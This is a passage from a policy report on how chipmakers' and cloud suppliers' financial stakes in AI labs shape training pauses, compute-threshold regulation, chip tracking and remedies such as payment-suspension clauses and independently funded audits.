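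The best evidence against a strong version of premise 5 is that OpenAI stopped even though it had taken Nvidia's money, needed Nvidia's guarantee, held AMD warrants and was looking for new investors. No supplier is publicly known to have tried to prevent it.

But this restraint required little sacrifice. The two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first covered only some training. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers didn't wait long for a replacement. OpenAI also had a financial reason to stop, because after the Hugging Face attack, a second accident could have cost it far more in lawsuits and lost customers than a few weeks' pause in training. The pauses therefore don't necessarily show that OpenAI would be willing to slow AI development more broadly.

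A six-month pause would have been much harder for OpenAI. At the third quarter's rate, it would have lost about $22 billion in that time, most of the $30 billion it was reportedly trying to raise in late September. It would have had to persuade investors to cover those losses while it wasn't training a better model. Anthropic could have paid for the same pause from its own reserves, so it wouldn't have needed anyone's agreement.

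It is hard to tell whether investors punished OpenAI for the restraint it showed. By early December it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, EconoTimes reported, down from about $1.4 trillion in September. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The missing October model may have cost it some sales, but shares across the AI industry also fell sharply that autumn, which alone could explain the lower valuation.

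### Competition or finance?

Anthropic has more money than OpenAI, but Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that it won't slow down alone. Anthropic gives competition as the reason, telling investors that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI.

In 2026 the lab with more money was less willing to hold back, the opposite of what we would expect if dependence on suppliers were the main obstacle. But two labs are a very small sample, and they faced different decisions. OpenAI stopped briefly to deal with particular failures, while Anthropic declined to slow its general progress for everyone's benefit. Anthropic might well pause after an accident of its own, and OpenAI hasn't offered to slow down alone either.

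Even without its contracts, Anthropic would have a financial reason not to pause while its rivals kept going, as would a lab with no debts and no suppliers among its shareholders. Suppose Anthropic's revenue would otherwise keep rising by $5.4 billion every quarter, and a pause that its rivals ignored froze it for two quarters. Anthropic would bring in $5.4 billion less in the first quarter and $10.8 billion less in the second. If growth then resumed at the old pace, revenue would remain $10.8 billion lower in every later quarter, or about $43 billion a year, than it would have been without the pause.

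If Anthropic keeps its contracts but every rival also agrees to stop training new models, customers have no better model to switch to, and Anthropic can sell them the capacity it had been using for training. The fixed payments hardly matter for the first year, but they become a strain from 2028 if sales of the existing models haven't grown enough to cover them.

Competition explains labs' refusal to slow down alone today better than supplier contracts do. The contracts matter more for a long pause, even one that binds everyone, because they limit how long a lab can go without growing. They could also make a lab's leaders argue for ending such a pause early.

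*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks who has the authority to stop a dangerous AI project, and finds that companies, investors and countries have arranged matters so that nobody does. It argues that the capital behind the labs "bets on speed". Investors can't take back what the labs have already built, and they have priced what is still to be built on the expectation that the labs will move fast. The paper concludes that capital "will not let the companies slow down". It cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

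As the paper argues, such commitments give investors and labs a reason to want growth. But its phrase "will not let" is too strong. Anthropic's suppliers have no votes they could use to block a pause, and OpenAI paused twice before the paper came out. Money that investors have already spent on data centres is gone whatever the lab does next, and the machines can still serve customers. Future payments are the real constraint, and Anthropic's become much larger only after September 2027.

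Anthropic's willingness to hold back may soon be tested. In November it told investors that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Rijo reports would trigger extra safety rules. If following those rules delayed a model by a few months, Anthropic could easily afford the delay, and it would be hard to blame its suppliers if it released the model without waiting.

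## Compute rules that depend on the chipmaker

A lab that promises to slow down can change its mind, and outsiders know little about its training beyond what it tells them. A government that wants to check that training independently can start with the lab's chips. Chipmakers know a lot about who has those chips and what the chips can do, but most of the big chipmakers now own part of a lab.

### Why chips are easy to regulate

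Training a frontier model takes large buildings and a lot of electricity, which are easy to detect. Governments can also stop a buyer from getting advanced chips and express the size of a training run as a single number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls these properties detectability, excludability and quantifiability. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them so easily.

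There are also very few manufacturers to watch. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while the nuclear goods that governments jointly control have between 6 and 59 each. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

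The price of chips helps too, because rules for large clusters barely affect hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

But so few companies are involved that one without a stake in a lab is hard to find. Even ASML bought about 11% of Mistral, a French AI developer, in 2025.

### The legal thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above it | Status |
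|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers publish a safety framework; all report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers register and publish a safety framework; all report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
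| Draft international agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | Training is banned | Proposal only |

The European threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest. A lower figure of 10²³ FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, but it comes from non-binding guidelines (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state opened its registration website on 10 November, and some news reports treated the law as already in force. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar law in Illinois also starts in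 2027.

Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November, according to 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026). A draft federal bill from June would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)).

The three laws place no requirements on chipmakers. Each developer calculates its own training compute and decides whether it is covered. Ansari found that no government had an independent technical way to check these figures. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required cloud companies to report very large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

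Owning shares in a lab therefore doesn't let a chipmaker corrupt how these laws work, although it could give the chipmaker a reason to lobby against them. There is little sign of such lobbying in New York. 張 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year before supporting it, but doesn't name any company that mainly sells chips. That fits the earlier estimate that reporting thresholds cost chip sellers almost nothing.

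### The proposed ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give chipmakers a much bigger role. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which could last for decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods.

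The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from inspectors representing both countries for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The hypothetical training run from the start of this report would use 120 times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The agreement would therefore also restrict some AI research.

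Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The agreement's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. That would be worse for Nvidia than the pauses considered earlier, because it would limit sales even to customers who only run finished models. So this proposal needs the most help from chipmakers and would give them the strongest reason to resist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

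### What regulators would need from a chipmaker

**Sales records** show who bought chips and how many. From these a regulator can estimate how long an owner would need to reach a threshold:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

The table uses the same speed as the first example in this report, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
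|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |

Sales records can show that a company with 1,000 chips almost certainly hasn't trained a model above California's threshold, but not whether a company with 100,000 chips has, because the larger company could have spent the month serving customers instead.

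Public information already shows who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to specific companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, leaving about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Nvidia's order book would probably identify some of these owners, but regulators would also need records from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell servers containing Nvidia's chips.

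**Customer checks** establish who will really use the chips, much as banks ask who owns a company before opening its account. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out. Nvidia now requires them to hand over lists of their customers before it allocates them any chips, according to a report by The Information relayed in Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia also reportedly wants foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

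These checks help Nvidia comply with the November rule on remote access, which applies to supplying Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores 15,824 points on the measure normally used in export rules, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The customer lists also help Nvidia commercially because they show which AI developers are renting its chips and how much they need.

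**Location verification** can rely on the speed of light. A chip sends a message to a computer in a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a one-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Network equipment adds delays, which make the estimate less exact. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

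**Usage metering** means counting the operations a chip performs. It would supply information that sales records lack, but it is the least developed of the four. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, which engineers designed to find faults, not to enforce laws. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, with up to 40,000 transistors each. Together they would equal at most about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that metering would take another four years to spread widely enough.

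A government could demand sales records from an unwilling chipmaker, but making the company design a good meter would be much harder. A company that didn't want to build one could truthfully report one technical problem after another, and few outsiders would know enough about its chips to judge whether it was trying to solve them.

### Which rules work without chipmakers

Regulators have other sources for much of this information.

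| Task | Who else could do it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Count a lab's chips | Cloud companies, server makers, inspectors | Ready for most large owners |
| Find out who rents chips | Cloud companies | Soon, if they coordinate |
| Locate data centres | Satellites, electricity companies, inspectors | Ready for large sites |
| Recognise training | Cloud companies, inspectors | Ready where the operator cooperates |

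Cloud companies already keep detailed records for billing. In one test that Ansari describes, software used signals such as power consumption and network traffic to identify AI training correctly 95% of the time, without any changes to the chips. Accuracy might be lower if an operator didn't cooperate, but researchers haven't tested this systematically.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size would need more than nine months to reach California's threshold, so governments could find sites doing such training without asking Nvidia. Rules with lower thresholds depend more on chipmakers. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, would also have to cover sites with 1,000 chips or fewer, and sales records would be one of the best ways to find them.

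Compute rules that don't rely on Nvidia can still rely on a shareholder in an AI lab. Amazon and Google are among the cloud companies with the most useful records, and both own far more of Anthropic than Nvidia does.

### The gatekeeper problem

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, in *Gatekeepers* (1986), asked when the law should make one private party responsible for stopping another's misconduct. Kraakman's gatekeepers can prevent an offence by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. The strategy makes sense under four conditions:

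- Punishing the offenders themselves doesn't deter enough serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the offender wants and wherever else it could go for help.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Chipmakers are unusually able to stop misconduct, because a lab that Nvidia refused to supply would have few other places to buy chips. It is less clear that they would do so. A chipmaker that reported a lab it partly owned could lose a customer and also reduce the value of its stake, whereas an accountant who refuses to sign off on a client's accounts may lose only that client.

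The law can try to outweigh that loss with a penalty for staying silent. For a company that cares only about money, the penalty has to be larger than

cost of reporting ÷ chance that its silence comes to light

Suppose a report of illegal training would cut Anthropic's value by 10%. Nvidia would lose about $1 billion on the shares it bought in November, and Amazon would lose about $16 billion. If a company that stayed silent had an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion for Nvidia and $32 billion for Amazon to make reporting worthwhile. New York's largest fine is $3 million, and it applies to developers, not their suppliers. Executives might worry more about prison or losing their export licences than about fines.

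Lost sales can matter just as much. At its October margin, Nvidia would also lose $1 billion if the report cost it $1.3 billion in orders. A chipmaker with no shares in the lab would still have that reason to keep quiet.

### What happened with auditors and rating agencies

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the auditors depend less on the factories. Their experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system, in which each factory picked and paid its own auditor.

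Each of the other factories got a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the fee. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from who paid the auditors and how much from the repeat measurements.

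Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies it rated in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before Standard & Poor's switched, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the agency had more to gain from being generous, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

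Both studies concern payment by the company being reported on, which resembles a chipmaker's interest in sales more than its shares in an AI lab. In *Large Shareholders and Credit Ratings* (2017), Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than its competitors did to important companies in the portfolios of its two largest shareholders. This is closer to the chipmaker's position as a shareholder, but Moody's didn't own those companies itself, so a chipmaker reporting on its own investment would have a more direct conflict.

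### How far the comparison holds

A chipmaker would mostly report facts, such as how many chips it shipped to a particular address, whereas a bond rating is a judgement, and a generous one is hard to prove wrong.

That difference is less reassuring than it sounds, because Gujarat's auditors also reported numbers. They could report false ones without being caught because usually nobody else had measured the same chimney. A chip sale, by contrast, leaves records at the factory, the server maker, the shipping company and the buyer, and Nvidia's financial auditors check its revenue. Hiding a delivery of 100,000 chips would require many people in several companies to lie consistently.

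The comparison is closer for customer checks. Chipmaker staff have to decide whether a new company in Singapore is a real business and whether its explanation for a huge order is believable. An employee who wants the sale can give the customer the benefit of the doubt without falsifying anything. Nvidia's new head of compliance will report to both the board and Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Reporting to the board should help if a doubtful order is also very profitable.

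Nvidia wouldn't be a neutral gatekeeper even if it sold its shares in AI labs, because it would still want to sell chips. The shares matter most when reporting a lab would hurt the lab without reducing chip orders. For example, a lab that trained an illegal model might have to delete it but could still use the same machines to serve customers.

This is still mostly hypothetical, because no rule now in force requires Nvidia to report on the training of a lab it partly owns. Its current checks are meant to keep chips from China, and its stakes in American labs give it a small reason to apply them strictly.

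### Nvidia's case against mandatory controls

In August 2025, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hidden way to control or disable a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find. Hospitals, airports and banks use the same kinds of chips, so one stolen key could do enormous damage.

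Reber's example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in 1993. It let officials with the right keys read private messages. Researchers soon found flaws, and hardly anyone wanted to buy it. Reber accepted software that helps customers find or monitor their own machines, provided they know about it and agree to use it.

The argument is strong against remote shutdown, which the draft international agreement lists as one possible way to enforce its limits. Anyone who gained control of a remote shutdown system could switch off much of the world's AI at once. The argument is weaker against location checks and meters that can't stop a chip from working, although any added code or circuit can contain mistakes.

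Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, because China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected backdoors in the H20. Nvidia's shares in AI labs probably don't explain the statement, because the company didn't announce its $100 billion plan for OpenAI until the following month, and location checks on exported chips don't restrict American labs.

Since then Nvidia has moved towards tracking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software, which is free, to help prevent smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. EconoTimes' *Nvidia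 Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

Reber objected specifically to secret or compulsory controls built into the hardware, so the requirement doesn't contradict him outright. But tracking is no longer voluntary for a neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips. The requirement also makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking is impractical.

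### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia was apparently less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. This is only the co-sponsor's side of a private conversation. If his account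 is accurate, it shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on an industry's own opinion of what is technically possible.

The March version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department could choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the bill doesn't require inspections to be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. Rehman also notes that the original bill had shorter deadlines, and suspects the industry got them extended.

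On 3 December, Tim Scott gave the last approval the bill needed to be added to the defence bill, according to Faisal. If it becomes law this month, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

The act would help governments locate exported chips but not determine what they are computing, so it would do little to enforce a training threshold. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. If the requirement covered data centres in the United States, Nvidia's technology could be used to enforce it on labs that Nvidia partly owns.

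## Ways to reduce the conflict of interest

Nvidia will want to sell chips whatever governments and labs do about its shareholdings. Five remedies could still address other parts of the problem by changing what a lab owes during a pause, what the public knows about its suppliers, how much of the lab those suppliers may own, who pays to check its training, and who bears the loss on stranded data centres.

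### Suspending payments during a safety pause

A suspension clause would let a lab postpone take-or-pay payments while it stops training for safety reasons. It addresses premise 5, that supplier money keeps labs from holding back. Nobody seems to have proposed one for AI contracts, although some existing contract terms are similar.

A force majeure clause excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from keeping a promise. A government order to stop training might count, depending on the wording, but a lab's own decision to stop wouldn't. Many of these clauses also don't excuse payments. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Oracle sent the notice in September 2026 because of energy delays. But Oracle's lease has "hell-or-high-water" terms, so it owes rent whether or not the site has power, according to *$ORCL’s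 New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms* (Mark, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

Compute contracts can also contain safety terms, though the known example favours the supplier. Sensemaker's blog post *Anthropic's compute week* describes a clause that would let a supplier take back Anthropic's capacity if the supplier objected to what the models produced.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists questions that decide data-centre disputes over force majeure. They include which obligation the event prevented, whether the clause excuses rent and loan defaults as well as delays, and whether relief under one contract passes to the others. A suspension clause would have to answer the same questions. These sample terms are one way to do it:

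| Term | Sample |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A government orders a pause, or the lab stops all training above a stated size after a serious safety finding |
| Certification | An evaluator that neither side chose confirms the reason within 14 days, then checks monthly that training has stopped |
| Length | Up to six months, once in any three years |
| Cost | The lab pays half the minimum during the pause and the rest, with interest, at the end of the contract |
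| Idle machines | The supplier may rent them out, and subtracts the income from what the lab owes |
| Lenders and guarantors | They agree in advance that a certified suspension is not a default |

The last term matters because other companies borrow against a lab's promises. In Kentucky, the developer TeraWulf is preparing data centres that Anthropic will lease for 20 years, for about $19 billion. Google guarantees the rent so that TeraWulf can borrow. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, found that for the first six years Google can't withdraw from a lease while its own chips there can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic. If Anthropic suspended its rent payments without everyone's consent, TeraWulf would still owe its lenders and might claim the money from Google.

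In theory, the clause should be cheap. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the price of computing at about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Suppose a lab rents one gigawatt for five years at $15 million per megawatt a year, or $75 billion. Under the sample terms, a six-month pause would postpone $3.75 billion in payments. Three years of simple interest on that amount at 9%, the normal rate on Anthropic's Broadcom notes, would add about $1 billion. Renting the same capacity on short contracts would cost an extra $25 billion a year, though some of that difference reflects the current shortage rather than the value of flexibility.

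A supplier might ask for much more than $1 billion. It would worry that a lab short of customers would claim to be pausing for safety, which is why the sample terms need an outside evaluator. It would also worry that every lab would suspend payments at once, when nobody else wanted the machines. Sellers of liquefied natural gas historically insisted on take-or-pay contracts because they needed them to secure financing, according to a comparison with chip rental by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. If nervous lenders pushed the price from $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, no lab would sign, because it would be paying an extra $25 billion over five years for the right to postpone $3.75 billion.

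The clause is easiest to get when chips are scarce. At the short-term price, the supplier could earn $20 billion by renting out the idle gigawatt for six months, compared with $7.5 billion under the original contract.

Labs could also commit to less at a time. The International Bar Association's *Pop goes the compute* describes framework contracts under which a data-centre buyer agrees the terms once and then orders capacity in phases of perhaps 20 to 30 megawatts. The buyer can pause between phases without breaching the contract. This protects a lab from having to pay for capacity it hasn't ordered yet, but not for capacity it already has.

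OpenAI would probably gain more from such terms than Anthropic, which could afford a six-month pause anyway.

### Disclosing stakes, contract terms and lobbying

Disclosure makes it easier to see when a chipmaker is lobbying for its own investments. It therefore addresses premises 3 and 4, that chipmakers act politically and that they change policy.

Anthropic's public offering revealed much about its contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $671.5 billion of signed compute contracts for Anthropic, $441.7 billion of it non-cancelable. OpenAI has signed for $730.4 billion, but it has made no public filing, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. Outsiders can therefore estimate how long Anthropic could afford a pause, but not how long OpenAI could.

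A useful rule would require every frontier lab to publish its suppliers' stakes in it, the conditions on money suppliers have promised but not paid, its rights to cancel, and any right a supplier has to be consulted. Suppliers would also report which side they took on each bill. US federal lobbying reports don't have to include that, but Iowa already requires lobbyists to declare whether they are for, against or undecided on a bill. Federal Trade Commission staff published some terms of the cloud companies' deals in 2025. No prominent AI proposal seems to include all these disclosures.

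The paperwork would cost large companies almost nothing. Some terms are commercially sensitive, such as the revenue targets that Anthropic redacted from its Google contract, but a regulator could read those in confidence.

Disclosure might not change much. Nvidia's stakes in the labs and Huang's opposition to new laws were both public in September, and the White House agreed with him anyway. Disclosure would do more to settle arguments about suppliers' influence than to reduce that influence.

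### Limiting suppliers' shares and votes

If lab stakes add materially to what a chipmaker would lose in a slowdown (premise 2), the direct remedy is to reduce those stakes. Limiting chipmakers' voting rights would achieve little at Anthropic, whose suppliers already hold non-voting shares.

The US government has tried to force such a sale, though to protect competition, not for safety. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, in the case over Google's search monopoly. It dropped the request in March 2025 because it feared unintended consequences for the AI industry. The European Union has a less strict rule for credit rating agencies. An agency must disclose when a shareholder owns at least 5% of both the agency and a company it rates, and may not rate the company if both stakes reach 10%.

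If Nvidia sold its shares in AI labs, it would still have a financial interest in chip sales. In the worked example of a six-month slowdown, Nvidia loses $53.1 billion with its lab stakes and $38.1 billion without them, so its CEO, Jensen Huang, would have almost the same reasons to oppose a pause.

A limit would affect Amazon and Google more. If no supplier could own over 5% of a lab, the two would together have to sell about 18% of Anthropic, worth roughly $200 billion at the offering price. That is far more than Anthropic raised in November, so the sales would have to take years. They could also backfire, because unrelated buyers would generally get the votes that the suppliers lack and might want fast growth even more than Google does. Under the earlier assumptions, Amazon also gains from a truce between labs only while it owns more than about 10% of Anthropic, so at 5% it would benefit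 more from a race.

Limits on chipmakers owning shares in labs would force the labs to find money elsewhere. A startup that borrowed $10 billion at 15% instead of 9% would pay an extra $600 million a year in interest. That might slow it down, which some safety advocates would welcome. But higher borrowing costs would hurt poorer labs most, and could send them to sovereign wealth funds or private lenders with their own reasons to want speed. Chipmakers could also replace shares with loans and guarantees, which bind a lab more tightly because it has to repay them.

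### Paying for verification independently

Regulators have less need to trust chipmakers as gatekeepers if someone else can check the labs. This addresses the concern that compute rules may depend on companies with a reason to ignore violations.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed recent plan. Each lab would log every job that runs on its chips and sort the jobs into two categories, research on more capable models and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had put in the second category. A third-party auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen want the reports to go into labs' financial filings as soon as possible, because misleading investors carries real penalties.

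The lab could then slow down by moving compute to other work. In the plan's example, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of a lab's compute, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. In their blog post on the plan, Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Because the chips stay in use, the plan also weakens premise 1, that a slowdown costs chipmakers money.

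Dean and Larsen concede that a lab determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a lab under a 15% cap could secretly use 21%, or 40% more than the rule allowed. In Gan's model, the speed of research progress grows with the square root of compute, so the lab would progress about 18% faster.

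An auditor that depends on the lab for its fees may be too lenient, as the factory experiment in Gujarat showed. As of 2025, METR avoided part of this problem by taking no payment from labs for its evaluations, although it accepted free access and computing credits. No prominent AI proposal seems to copy the central fund that paid Gujarat's auditors.

In the United States, a compulsory fee on listed companies pays for the board that inspects their auditors, and no company can withhold the fee because it dislikes a finding. A similar levy of 0.1% on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise about $430 million a year for AI auditors at the October rate of sales. But if the auditors' budget rose with chip sales, they would have a stake in those sales too, so the budget should be fixed.

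Auditors with independent funding could still be biased. Few people outside the labs understand frontier training, so auditors would often be former or future employees of the companies they inspect. A government that favoured faster AI development could also cut the auditors' budget or appoint a friendly director.

### Compensating owners, as Germany did for coal

Germany agreed to pay two companies to close power stations that burn lignite, a very polluting coal. A similar scheme for AI would compensate data centre owners if a pause made their data centres less valuable. It also targets premise 1, and might make the owners less determined to fight a pause. Nobody seems to have developed such a proposal for AI.

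German law requires coal power to end by 2038. It names RWE and LEAG and entitles them to €2.6 billion and €1.75 billion respectively, according to the European Commission's decision. The Commission had to approve the payments because EU law generally prohibits state aid.

Germany notified the Commission of its plans in December 2020. Approval took three years for RWE and almost five for LEAG. During the review, Germany changed its method of calculating RWE's lost profits, according to Modern Power Systems. The Commission accepted that RWE's plants were still profitable and that the company needed an incentive to close them.

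LEAG's payment has two parts, according to Particle.news' *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag*. About €1.2 billion covers restoring the mines and supporting workers, and is due regardless of the exact closing dates. LEAG gets up to €550 million more only if the plants would have made money after those dates. LEAG and the government signed the agreement in December 2025 (Linklaters, 2025).

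The second part is the more useful model for AI, because data centres can do other work during a pause. If a site would have made $5 billion a year with training but makes $4 billion by serving customers, the state would owe its owner the $1 billion difference each year. It would owe nothing if serving customers paid just as well.

Lost profits would be much harder to estimate than they were for coal. In August, Nvidia forecast about $120 billion more revenue for its next year than analysts had expected. Owners would base their claims on the higher forecasts.

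Germany paid the owners of the power stations, not the companies that might have sold equipment to those owners. If compensation for an AI pause worked the same way, cloud companies and data-centre developers would have less reason to resist it, but Nvidia would still lose its sales. Covering the $32.2 billion of chip profit in the worked example would cost nearly seven times what Germany promised both coal companies.

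Compensation can also encourage overbuilding. Germany's lignite plants already existed, so paying their owners couldn't encourage more construction, but AI data centres are still being built. A developer who sees a 20% chance that a pause will halve the value of a $10 billion site faces an expected loss of $1 billion. If taxpayers cover that loss, the developer may build sites that would otherwise be too risky, and each new site adds to the compensation a pause would require.

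A government could limit compensation to sites that were under contract before it announced the scheme. It would have to announce the cut-off and the scheme on the same day, because companies with advance warning would rush to sign contracts.

### Why the order matters

A lab can bargain over a suspension clause before it signs a contract, but afterwards its supplier has no reason to give up guaranteed income for free. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom’s Hidden Payment Schedule* explains that payments generally start only when the supplier delivers the capacity, and that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two to three years to build. Many contracts from 2025 and 2026 will therefore become expensive only between 2027 and 2029, when a lab may most want to stop.

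A six-month pause would be more expensive for Anthropic the later it started, because the company's scheduled payments rise. It owes about $35 billion for an average six months in the year to September 2027, and about $58 billion for six months after that. Starting the pause a year later would therefore add $23 billion in fixed bills, even if Anthropic signed no new contracts.

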